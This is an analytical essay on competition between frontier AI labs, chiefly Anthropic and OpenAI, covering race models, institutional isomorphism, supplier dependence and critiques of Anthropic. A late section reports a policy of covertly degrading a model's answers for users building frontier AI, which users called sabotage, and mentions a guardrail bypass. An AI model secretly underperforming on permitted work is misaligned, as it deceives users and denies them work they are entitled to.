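Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about information. They found that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until release, because it can build up a lead before its rival responds. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any moment, while society's ability to make AI safe improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that safety level, there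 is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race if this risk is low, hold back out of self-interest if it is high, and may do either in between, as in the two-company example. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, but even progress almost as fast as the firms' top speed doesn't rule out a race.

The two results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them more reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and each can resume racing if the other does. Frontier labs release new AI models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. But labs can't see everything their rivals have built, since a lab can delay releasing a new model for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

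### What turns a race into cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked how AI companies might escape such a race. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, more than a year before Amodei left. They identified five things that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will too:

- it trusts the others to do the same
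- everyone gains a lot if all are careful
- a company that is careful alone doesn't lose much
- a company that cuts safety alone doesn't gain much
- everyone loses a lot if nobody is careful

Whether a company should be careful depends on how the average payoff of care compares with that of carelessness, given how likely its rival is to be careful. In the third column of the two-company example, a company should be careful if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be. In the second column, carelessness has the higher payoff even if the rival is certain to be careful. Meetings and goodwill can therefore help in the third case, but in the second the payoffs themselves have to change.

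Askell and colleagues suggested four ways to improve the odds of cooperation. Companies could correct false beliefs about how much their interests conflict, and work together on shared research problems. They could also open more of their development to outside scrutiny, ideally in steps small enough that neither side would gain much by cheating at any one of them. Fourth, companies, governments and customers could reward high standards and penalise low ones. OpenAI had already made a more radical commitment in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. If rivals believed such a promise, coming second would be less frightening.

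Competition law is one obstacle to cooperation between labs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several things labs could do together, such as testing one another's models, sharing accident reports and agreeing to pause at a danger threshold. A court might see an agreement to slow down as competitors conspiring to restrict output. Fear of a court case could deter the companies even if they would win it, and in 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what the law allows.

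### How much faster is a race?

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the difference between racing and coordinating. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future value of all three.

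Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. If one rule binds all the labs, the required reduction is r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. For a racing lab, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only its own part of the danger it adds. The second term arises because a lab that delays gives up some of its chance of the prize. In the main case, r is 0.25% a month and the required reduction for a racing lab is 8.3%, or 33 times as high.

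| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the coordinated share | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | differs by lab | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability. Gan then set κ so that labs in the model would choose that share. The model shows that if the danger is this high and labs still go this fast, impatience and the failure to count harm to others are not enough to explain their speed. It can't show that competition is why real labs move as fast as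 they do, because their speed was assumed from the start.

The results also depend on how dangerous AI is. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest for the prize explains less of the gap between the two. If racing carries a chance below about 12%, labs would exceed the assumed speed even without a contest. The coordinated pace is close to a halt, partly because the model leaves out what customers and the public would gain from getting better AI sooner. The row with a 12-month limit is therefore a better guide to what a real agreement might achieve.

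In the main version of the model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. With two labs, each would devote 11% of its computing power to capability. With three, the share would be 50%, and with four it would be 95%, the most the model allows. This assumes that extra labs don't add to the total danger at a given pace. If they do, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise found that splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. These results count against the early defence of Anthropic that one more competitor gave OpenAI no new reason to hurry.

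Gan shows that labs would slow to the coordinated pace by themselves if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its research added. Frontier labs are far from meeting this condition, since they keep most of their capability research secret. What they do publish comes late and leaves things out. The model also ignores the help that publication gives foreign rivals. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race either.

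The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company's restraint can slow the others if its commitment is credible. That condition is hard to meet for a company that reserves the right to relax its rules if rivals don't match them. In Gan's main case, restraint by one lab achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. If the prize were smaller, a little restraint by one lab could even make the others speed up.

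Neither model includes published safety techniques or competition for recruits, so both leave out part of the case for the race to the top. But one finding is close to Amodei's premise that staying out would not stop the race. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they raced. As Dziuda put it, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". She and her co-authors also think this may be why racing companies ask for regulation.

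### Why medicines and airlines are different

Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't generally compete by neglecting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, industry standards, lawsuits and customers make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. A drug company has to test a medicine in trials and satisfy a regulator before selling it, so it can't get ahead by skipping the trials.

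Airline passengers can't judge the software that flies the plane, but regulators certify aircraft, and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes. From 1978, the United States let airlines compete freely on fares and routes but kept its safety rules, and flying continued to get safer. The system can still fail. Boeing developed the 737 MAX quickly to answer a new Airbus model, and regulators left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

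Industries have also policed themselves with some success, usually with government backing. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body with a voluntary programme run by chemical companies. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a federal regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

AI lacks much of this. Customers can't tell how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and often its developers can't either. Many of the possible victims are not customers. Regulators would need technical knowledge that few of them had in 2019, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. California's SB 53 and other laws have since filled part of the gap, but new models, unlike new drugs, don't need approval from an American regulator.

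Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates two kinds of accident. Chatbots that make up facts annoy customers every day, so the company that fixes the problem first gains business. Rare catastrophes don't reduce a company's sales until they happen, and preventing them brings no reliable advantage. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Trout concludes that competition improves everyday reliability while driving a race to the bottom on catastrophic risk, and recommends compulsory insurance. Trout works for a company that insures AI and could profit from such a law. The evidence for a race to the bottom is indirect, and includes press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority.

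### What the models leave out

One objection is that companies have different aims. Askell and colleagues accept this. To study a worst case, they assumed that companies care only about profit, but they said they didn't find this assumption plausible and warned that treating companies this way could make it come true. Fudenberg and Koh also note that restraint would be easier if firms cared about the harm to society.

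Good intentions may still not be enough. Suppose one of the two companies in the example also cares about harm to the public, and so counts an accident as a loss of 800 instead of 500. If the accident hurts both companies and the risk is 5%, this company prefers to be careful as long as its rival is. But the rival cuts safety regardless, and the well-meaning company then does better, even by its own standards, if it cuts safety too. It would stay careful alone only if it counted the loss as more than 3,000. The structural claim is therefore too strong if it says that aims never matter, because a company that cared that much would act differently. But that company would win only 20% of the time, which could make it hard to keep investors.

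A second objection is that a reputation for safety pays, as Amodei has argued about business customers. But customers mostly reward what they can see. According to the economic research that Trout reviews, reputation can partly make up for missing information about safety, but less so as competition increases. When customers judge the whole industry together, a careless company also benefits from its rivals' good reputation. Reputation is therefore a good reason to expect more reliable chatbots, but a weaker one to expect expensive precautions against events that have never happened.

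For the question of convergence, the models' most serious limitation is that they mostly start with identical players, so they can't show that different companies will become similar. Gan's labs have the same computing power, technology and payoffs, and the model is solved for an outcome in which they all behave alike. Armstrong's teams differ in skill but have the same aims. The models can still show how careful similar companies will be.

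In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm can get ahead of the other, and the two then behave differently. In the cooperative equilibrium, the trailing firm always races, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond the safety level and then pauses. The leader has a selfish reason to stop, because the risk of disaster depends only on the most capable firm. If real companies worked this way, their conduct would depend more on their position in the race than on who founded them. Restraint by Anthropic while it led would then be little evidence of its values, unless it also held back when it was behind.

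## How imitation, money, staff and the state make organisations alike

Sociologists have studied for decades how different organisations become alike, a question the race models leave open. DiMaggio and Powell gave the best-known answer in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983) and called the process institutional isomorphism. They began with the paradox that once organisations form a recognisable field, such as hospitals or publishers, the people running them make them more similar by repeatedly trying to change them.

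Part of the idea came from what Powell saw through his office window at Yale in 1979. As Harrison recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (2024), students came to campus in jeans and vivid colours, then changed in the bathrooms into white shirts and navy jackets before interviews with consulting firms. The students thought they needed these clothes to be taken seriously, though the clothes made nobody better at consulting. In DiMaggio and Powell's theory, organisations likewise adopt whatever regulators, funders and peers regard as proper, whether or not it helps them do their work. In this theory, unlike in the race models, a company may adopt or drop a practice mainly because of how others will see it.

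### Three routes to likeness

*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews about four decades of research on the theory, which distinguishes three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from anyone who can punish an organisation or cut off its resources, most often the state. For example, since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Felstead notes that such rules raise the minimum standard of safety practices for all the labs together.

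Mimetic pressure leads managers who don't know what will work to copy organisations that seem successful. In December 2024 Google released Deep Research, an AI agent that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report. In February 2025 OpenAI and the search company Perplexity each released a similar agent with the same name. The timing is weak evidence of imitation, since OpenAI may well have started work on its agent before Google released its own. The shared name is better evidence, though a company might also choose a name because customers already understand it.

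Normative pressure comes from professions. People with similar training, who meet and read one another's work, develop similar ideas of good practice and take them to their employers. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share safety information. Felstead lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing this information could lead safety staff at rival companies to develop common standards. But Felstead found very few public details of how the agreement works, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed what any of the companies do.

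An organisation can face all three pressures at once. DiMaggio and Powell watched this happen at WNET, a public television station in New York, after the Reagan administration cut its government funding. The station had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, and organisations tend to copy their competitors in uncertain times. WNET also hired consultants, who spread a few standard models of management from client to client. They advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it ended up looking like other broadcasters. Even researchers on the spot would have struggled to say how much each pressure contributed.

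### Likeness on paper

The theory is famous, but much of the evidence for it is indirect. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that most studies assume organisations in the same field grow alike, and then examine how particular practices spread. Few measure whether the organisations became more similar. One exception, a 2009 meta-study, found that all three pressures contribute to similarity.

The answer also depends on what researchers measure. One study found that American colleges' programmes became more varied as the field matured, because colleges were competing for students. Another study found British public bodies very similar when it measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less so when it measured convergence on a common practice. OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise both comply with a new rule and remain almost as different as before.

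Organisations can also comply only on paper, which sociologists call decoupling. Managers at Sweden's state railway expected a radical reform to cause near chaos, and were surprised when the trains ran much as before. American companies that were late to adopt long-term pay plans for their chief executives were less likely to put them into effect than early adopters, which had expected the plans to be useful. The late adopters were mostly responding to outside pressure. American companies were also more likely to decouple when their top executives had power over the board.

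These findings weaken the best example of upward convergence, the spread of safety frameworks. If AI companies behave like the companies in the pay study, the frameworks that followed Anthropic's are more likely than Anthropic's to exist only on paper. But the first frameworks came out so close together that this is only a reason to check. A company that publishes first can also stop following its own rules. Decoupling relies on outsiders not looking closely, so it would be harder at any company that gave evaluators employee-like access.

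### The power of computing suppliers

Coercive pressure can come from sources other than a government. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) developed the theory of resource dependence, which holds that whoever supplies what an organisation cannot do without gains a say in its conduct. One of the book's case studies was of American defence contractors, whose main customer was the government.

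According to *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013), the theory defines A's power over B as the extent to which A controls resources that B values and can't get elsewhere. These can be money, physical goods, information or legitimacy, although legitimacy matters mainly when whoever grants it also controls one of the others. Two organisations can have power over each other, because a supplier may need its customer just as much as the customer needs the supplier. An organisation usually depends on several others that want different things, so it can't satisfy them all.

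Pfeffer later complained that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. Wry and colleagues examined every study in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011, and found that most mentioned it only in passing. The theory's specific predictions, such as those about mergers, alliances and shared board members, have held up fairly well.

Frontier labs depend on suppliers of computing power. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes a 2023 report in which Kak and colleagues wrote that almost every AI start-up and research lab relied on Microsoft, Amazon and Google to train its systems and reach customers. The reliance on them to reach customers gives a cloud company a second source of influence. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), chip and cloud companies can ration scarce capacity, set licensing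 terms or refuse to serve a customer.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest map of these relationships. The team used a language model to extract ties from more than 13,000 news and company announcement documents about 36 AI model developers, published between November 2022 and October 2026. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. When the team checked 50 ties by hand, 45 were fully correct, one was partly wrong and four could no longer be checked.

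Computing is the most concentrated part of the map. The most connected tenth of its 740 companies account for 85.5% of the ties. But Cen and colleagues counted every relationship equally, whether it was a minor partnership or a contract worth billions. They think measuring by revenue would probably show more concentration.

Four suppliers have ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the table, the figures for Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments in OpenAI, and for Amazon's investment in Anthropic, come from documents that Cen and colleagues collected. The other figures come from the companies' announcements in November 2025. All are as reported at the time, and some have since changed.

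| Supplier | Tie to OpenAI | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Had invested more than $13 billion by April 2026 | Agreed to invest up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing |
| Nvidia | Signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion, but by February 2026 was reportedly close to investing about $20 billion | Agreed to invest up to $10 billion |
| Amazon | Sold it $38 billion of computing | Agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion |
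| Google | Offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service | Investor and supplier of chips and computing |

Shared suppliers make two companies alike only if the suppliers want the same things from both. Nvidia and the cloud companies have an interest in both labs growing quickly, because a lab that trained fewer or smaller models would buy less computing. Their interest in expensive precautions is less obvious, although a part-owner would lose money if its lab caused a disaster. Their ties to both labs give them the means to push them in the same direction, but the contracts are mostly private, so there is little direct evidence of what suppliers have asked for.

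A supplier's power over a lab depends on the lab being unable to get the resource elsewhere, so a lab can weaken that power by finding other suppliers. OpenAI has done this, and one of the documents in the map describes its partnership with Microsoft in April 2026 as "transactional, not exclusive". Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as on Nvidia's. As each lab adds suppliers, the two labs' suppliers overlap more, but each supplier has less power over either lab. Growing overlap is therefore ambiguous evidence that the labs are converging.

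The map also groups organisations that have many ties in common. OpenAI is in a group with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank. Anthropic's group includes Amazon, Salesforce, the data company Palantir and US federal agencies. The two labs thus still had largely separate partners, at least when Cen and colleagues added up four years of ties. That total counts early ties as much as recent ones, so it may understate the current overlap.

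### Staff who change employers

Skilled researchers are another resource that a lab can't easily replace. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back as chief executive within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it depended on staff who could work elsewhere and on a supplier, Microsoft, that was ready to hire them.

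Staff who leave take methods and standards with them. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that executives who change companies help spread practices. One study of an elite bank looking for ideas to copy found that it favoured highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. Anthropic's founding transferred staff and their practices from OpenAI on a very large scale.

Staff have continued to move to Anthropic from its rivals. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, joined Anthropic in May 2024. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. These ratios don't show how many people moved, or whether they worked on safety.

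If companies copy their recruits' former employers, this imbalance should move Anthropic towards OpenAI and Google DeepMind more than it moves them towards Anthropic. Amodei's theory of recruitment predicts the opposite, because he thinks rivals improve their practices to stop losing people. Both effects could happen at once, since recruits may bring their old employer's engineering methods but reject the conduct that made them leave, as Anthropic's founders did. We can't tell the two effects apart from the ratios alone.

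Shared professional standards can also slow the spread of a practice. Mutual fund companies with a strong group of financial analysts were much slower to adopt index funds, which many analysts considered improper. If safety researchers at several labs thought a looser rule was unacceptable, they might delay it in the same way. This depends on how much influence they have inside each company and whether they stay.

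### Why companies also stay different

A company just like its rivals has to compete with all of them for the same customers. But Deephouse (1996), in *Does Isomorphism Legitimate?*, found that commercial banks with more typical strategies had more legitimacy with regulators and the media. Deephouse (1999), in *It's a question (and theory) of strategic balance*, weighed this benefit against the advantage of facing less competition. He concluded from another study of banks that moderate similarity brings the best results. He wrote that firms should be "as different as legitimately possible" (quoted in Zhao and Glynn, 2022, *Optimal Distinctiveness*).

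Later findings are mixed. *Strategic similarity and firm performance* repeated Deephouse's test in 155 Chinese manufacturing industries and found that his result holds only in some contexts. Haans, in *What's the value of being different when everyone is?*, compared the websites of 69,188 Dutch creative businesses and surveyed 2,279 people in the sector. Where most businesses were alike, the very typical and the very unusual did best, and those in between did worst. Where businesses already varied a lot, being different had no effect. The best amount of difference for a company may therefore depend on how alike its rivals are.

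Timing matters too, according to the research that Zhao and Glynn review. Early satellite radio companies stressed what they had in common until the public understood the new service, then stressed their differences. In 78 new categories of video game, conforming helped new products sell at first, but being moderately different worked better later. If AI follows this pattern, labs should have more room to differ now than in 2023. Radio and games differ greatly from AI, though, and neither industry needed such large sums from so few suppliers.

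Companies can also follow convention in one respect to make up for being unusual in another. Zhao and Glynn cite a study in which family firms closely followed their industry's financial norms to reassure people who distrusted family control. Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation with an unusual stated purpose, which may give it a similar reason to look conventional to investors.

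This research points to a problem for the race to the top. If customers choose Anthropic because it seems more careful than OpenAI, Anthropic loses that advantage when OpenAI catches up. Amodei wants rivals to copy Anthropic's practices, but the company benefits commercially from staying visibly ahead. It could achieve both by continually raising its own standards, or by keeping its reputation for being more careful while the gap in actual conduct narrows, since customers mostly reward what they can see.

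Together, the theories suggest that the two labs should be most alike in their published rules and reports, which regulators and the press can compare, and in their technical methods, which staff take with them when they change jobs. Dependence on the same suppliers should also push both labs towards rapid growth. Lasting differences are more likely in brand, products and choice of customers. Internal safety work is the hardest to predict, because professional standards might keep it alike, but a company could also neglect it without losing legitimacy, since outsiders can't see it.

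Recent studies have applied related ideas to AI companies without testing these predictions. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) offers a framework for tracing how pressures from the state, the market, communities and professions influence decisions about a model's values. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats labs as species in an ecosystem and sorts them by openness, type of model and level of capability. This classification puts OpenAI and Anthropic together on the closed side, opposite Meta and Mistral, and is too coarse to detect most differences between the two closed labs. Cen and colleagues measured who deals with whom, which may make organisations more alike. To measure likeness itself, researchers would have to score OpenAI and Anthropic on the same practice at several dates and record which one changed.

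## The view that the real difference is not about safety

People who believe in a race to the top and people who hold the structural view disagree about what competition does to a careful company, but both accept that Anthropic started as one. Others doubt that safety was ever the main difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Some critics say Anthropic's founders did as much as anyone to speed AI up. Others say the company uses safety as a brand, or to justify doing what its business needs. People at OpenAI say the two companies instead disagree about who should hold the technology.

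### The founders as accelerators

Some critics in the AI safety community call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists", meaning people who sped up AI while giving safety reasons for it. Their evidence comes largely from the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, and most of it concerns what the founders did before leaving the company.

In 2017 one of Dario Amodei's teams was teaching a simulated agent to do backflips. People compared short clips of its behavior, and the agent learned to produce more of what they preferred. Amodei wanted to use this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, beyond toy problems. He told Hao in 2019 that he needed a language model good enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Alec Radford's GPT-1 was too limited, so he and Radford trained larger models together, ending with GPT-2.

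OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could be dangerous, and a bigger model might be more so. According to Hao, Amodei concluded that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train one model, at a time when a few dozen was considered a lot. Some colleagues thought that growing more gradually would be more predictable. Amodei insisted, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever supported him. The result was GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as any earlier model of its type.

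In January 2020, Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic also published the paper on "scaling laws", which described how a language model improves with more data, parameters and computing power. The critics consider publishing it reckless for anyone who wanted extra time for safety research, because competitors could learn from it what to do next.

Whether it mattered depends on what competitors would have done anyway. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. But until ChatGPT alarmed them, Google's leaders had rejected a proposal to pool the company's efforts, and Meta's leaders weren't interested. She concludes that no other company, in Silicon Valley or China, would have spent so much so early. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. This is plausible, but nobody can know what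 would have happened without OpenAI, and Google's researchers had already invented the underlying design.

The founders' defence is that scaling and safety research were meant to go together. Learning from human feedback needed capable models, and a laboratory with a long lead could take time to make its model safe before releasing it. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 called the critique one-sided and said many of its factual claims were wrong. Another defender argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, they mostly leave the work to people who worry less, and delay it only a little.

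Hao's account partly supports this defence, since the feedback research came first and led to the larger models. But getting ahead and then waiting works only for someone who controls when the models are released, and Amodei didn't. OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3, apparently against his wishes.

At Anthropic he has that control, and the company's decision to hold back Mythos looks a lot like his plan for GPT-3. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct a similar plan, in which Anthropic races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses and uses its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would make the pause nearly worthless. But CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been, and that its models are less misaligned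 in ordinary ways than OpenAI's.

If the founders wanted to advance AI quickly all along, Anthropic never drifted away from caution, and there is much less downward convergence to explain. It would probably keep training stronger models as fast as it can, even if rivals slowed down, and be careful mainly about release. On the structural view, Anthropic speeds up because of its rivals and should slow down when they do.

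A former employee's testimony fits this prediction badly. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so the account of the early years is second-hand, though it agrees with what the founders said publicly in 2022. Zarkesh also reports that by late November 2026 Anthropic was delaying its next big training run and had moved many capabilities researchers to safety work. A company that cared about caution only at release would have had no reason to do either unless something forced it to.

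### Safety as a brand

Amodei has told colleagues that OpenAI and other rivals are like tobacco companies knowingly selling a harmful product, according to the Wall Street Journal history that To Vima carried. People inside Anthropic say the matching brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative". Anthropic brought that strategy to a mass audience during the 2026 Super Bowl, with advertisements that attacked OpenAI, without naming it, for deciding to put ads in its chatbot.

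The campaign was about how a chatbot earns money. Someone who dislikes ads might switch to Claude without an opinion on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The vagueness of the word "healthy" is useful to Anthropic, because customers who trust it on ads may also give it credit on safety.

Anthropic could be sincere and still have a safety brand, since a company that really was safer would want people to know. But the brand makes some precautions more profitable than others. If safety were only a brand, Anthropic would keep the precautions that customers notice and drop expensive ones that they don't. It would also have a commercial reason to play down any improvement at OpenAI, because its image as the healthy alternative depends on OpenAI looking worse. Under Amodei's theory of a race to the top, every improvement at OpenAI would count as a success, so Anthropic would have reason to acknowledge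 it.

### Safety as a licence

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), the business analyst Ben Thompson sympathises with the cynics who treat Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Days after Anthropic released Fable, the version of Mythos with guardrails, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals because of a reported way to bypass the guardrails. Anthropic, which had wanted governments to take such dangers seriously, replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws.

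Thompson nevertheless thinks the cynics are wrong about Anthropic's motive. Its safety justifications are effective, he writes, because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". Its people believe that only they take superintelligence seriously enough, which lets them make decisions in good conscience that favor the business.

In Thompson's account, competitors, mainly in China, can train cheap models on the outputs of expensive ones, so a lab that only sells access to a model may never recover its costs. A lab that deals directly with users is in a more durable position, and if customers do their work inside its products, it also collects data that makes those products better. Thompson therefore expected Anthropic to meet these business needs by offering more products for particular kinds of work and restricting other companies' direct access to its models, and to give safety as the reason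 for both.

Thompson found two examples in the launch of Fable and Mythos. Anthropic announced that it would keep all user data for 30 days, saying it needed to do so to stop people getting round the safeguards. He could imagine safety one day "compelling" the company to train on that data as well.

The other example was more controversial. Anthropic said that Fable would become less effective, without users seeing it, when anyone used it to develop frontier language models. The company could alter the user's instructions or adjust the model's internal workings. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it was worried that Claude would speed up developers whose systems were as dangerous as Anthropic's "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". After protests, Anthropic agreed to pass such requests to a weaker model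 and tell the user. Thompson still took the original policy as a sign that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be building frontier models.

Anthropic's stated reason and the commercial one are both coherent, which is Thompson's point. A better test is whether Anthropic accepts similar limits itself. In October it was letting Claude lead about a quarter of its AI development tasks, so it evidently doesn't object to AI speeding up its own AI research.

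Later events support Thompson on one of these policies but not the other. In November, users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that the company did not degrade answers "at serving time" but had "limited some AI research skills in training" with Fable 5.2. Anthropic had kept the aim of the June policy and changed the method. Thompson had also expected Anthropic to use safety as a reason to collect more data, but Zarkesh writes that competitive pressure led it to restore the option of having no data retained. In that case, Anthropic gave up both the data and the safety measure to keep its customers, which is closer to what the structural view would predict.

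Thompson also goes too far in suggesting that every policy Anthropic adopts for safety is "great for business". Anthropic lost customers because of its biological filters and lost part of a lead by delaying Mythos. His argument is more convincing as a claim about close decisions, where a sincere person with a stake in the answer could decide either way. Zarkesh, who saw such decisions from inside, makes this narrower claim. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification seemed to be needed for any decision that might let it fall behind.

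Zarkesh adds that this reasoning gives employees a motive to think badly of OpenAI. The more they trust its leaders, the harder it is to justify their own part in the race. People who see themselves as altruists find this uncomfortable to consider, and Zarkesh admits to not recognising the extent of it until after leaving. This is one person's view, but Zarkesh still credits Anthropic with real sacrifices.

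Later conduct can test the licence argument against the structural view. If competition alone drives the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI should be about equally aggressive under equal pressure. If Thompson is right, Anthropic should sometimes go further than OpenAI, for example in hindering other developers or defying the government, because it feels entitled to. It should also be slow to accept a common rule that would make it lose its lead, whether or not its stated objections are good.

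### Do the leaders act on what they believe?

Thompson worries because Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, complains that they don't act on their words, and that the company's public communication is "slimy". One of his examples is a September 2026 television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

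Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, was blunter than Amodei. Fortune (2026) quoted him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei has given similar odds on other occasions. He may not regard 10% as high, but most viewers would, and they did not hear the number.

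An evasive answer on television is weaker evidence than a decision about what to build. The more serious part of Soares's charge is his demand that Anthropic do everything it can to end the race. He published it two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, so he evidently did not think the call was enough. Mowshowitz is friendlier to the company but leaves room for the same conclusion, writing that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

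If Soares is right, Anthropic will keep warning about extinction in essays, use softer language with mass audiences, and stop short of measures that would end its own race to superintelligence. Softer language doesn't obviously help Amodei's "race to the top", since he wants public opinion to push rivals towards caution. Competitive pressure could explain the softening, but then OpenAI should be softening its language in the same way.

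### Who should hold the technology

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2026 that the two companies differ over who should hold the technology. In his account, OpenAI stands for wide access and Anthropic for guardianship, which means deciding on other people's behalf what they can safely have. On this view, Anthropic's caution is sincere but comes from a low opinion of what the public can handle.

Brockman traces the disagreement to the 2016 argument in the group house. According to To Vima, he came away believing that Amodei and Karnofsky did not want the public to know what was happening at the frontier of AI, though Amodei had argued for telling the government first. Brockman is a competitor interpreting the argument in hindsight. His own record on wide access is also mixed, since in 2017 he proposed selling AGI to a handful of nuclear powers.

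Altman raised a related objection in a post in October 2026, after the New York Times reported that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah had been meeting religious leaders to discuss whether models might be conscious and how to give them morals. Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, called the post a veiled shot at Anthropic. Altman wrote that ascribing "religious force or a surrender of human judgment to AI models" was "a real safety issue". He was objecting to treating the model itself as a guardian. A company could keep tight control of its models without wanting people to defer to them, so this disagreement is separate from the one about access, though OpenAI has reason to treat them as one.

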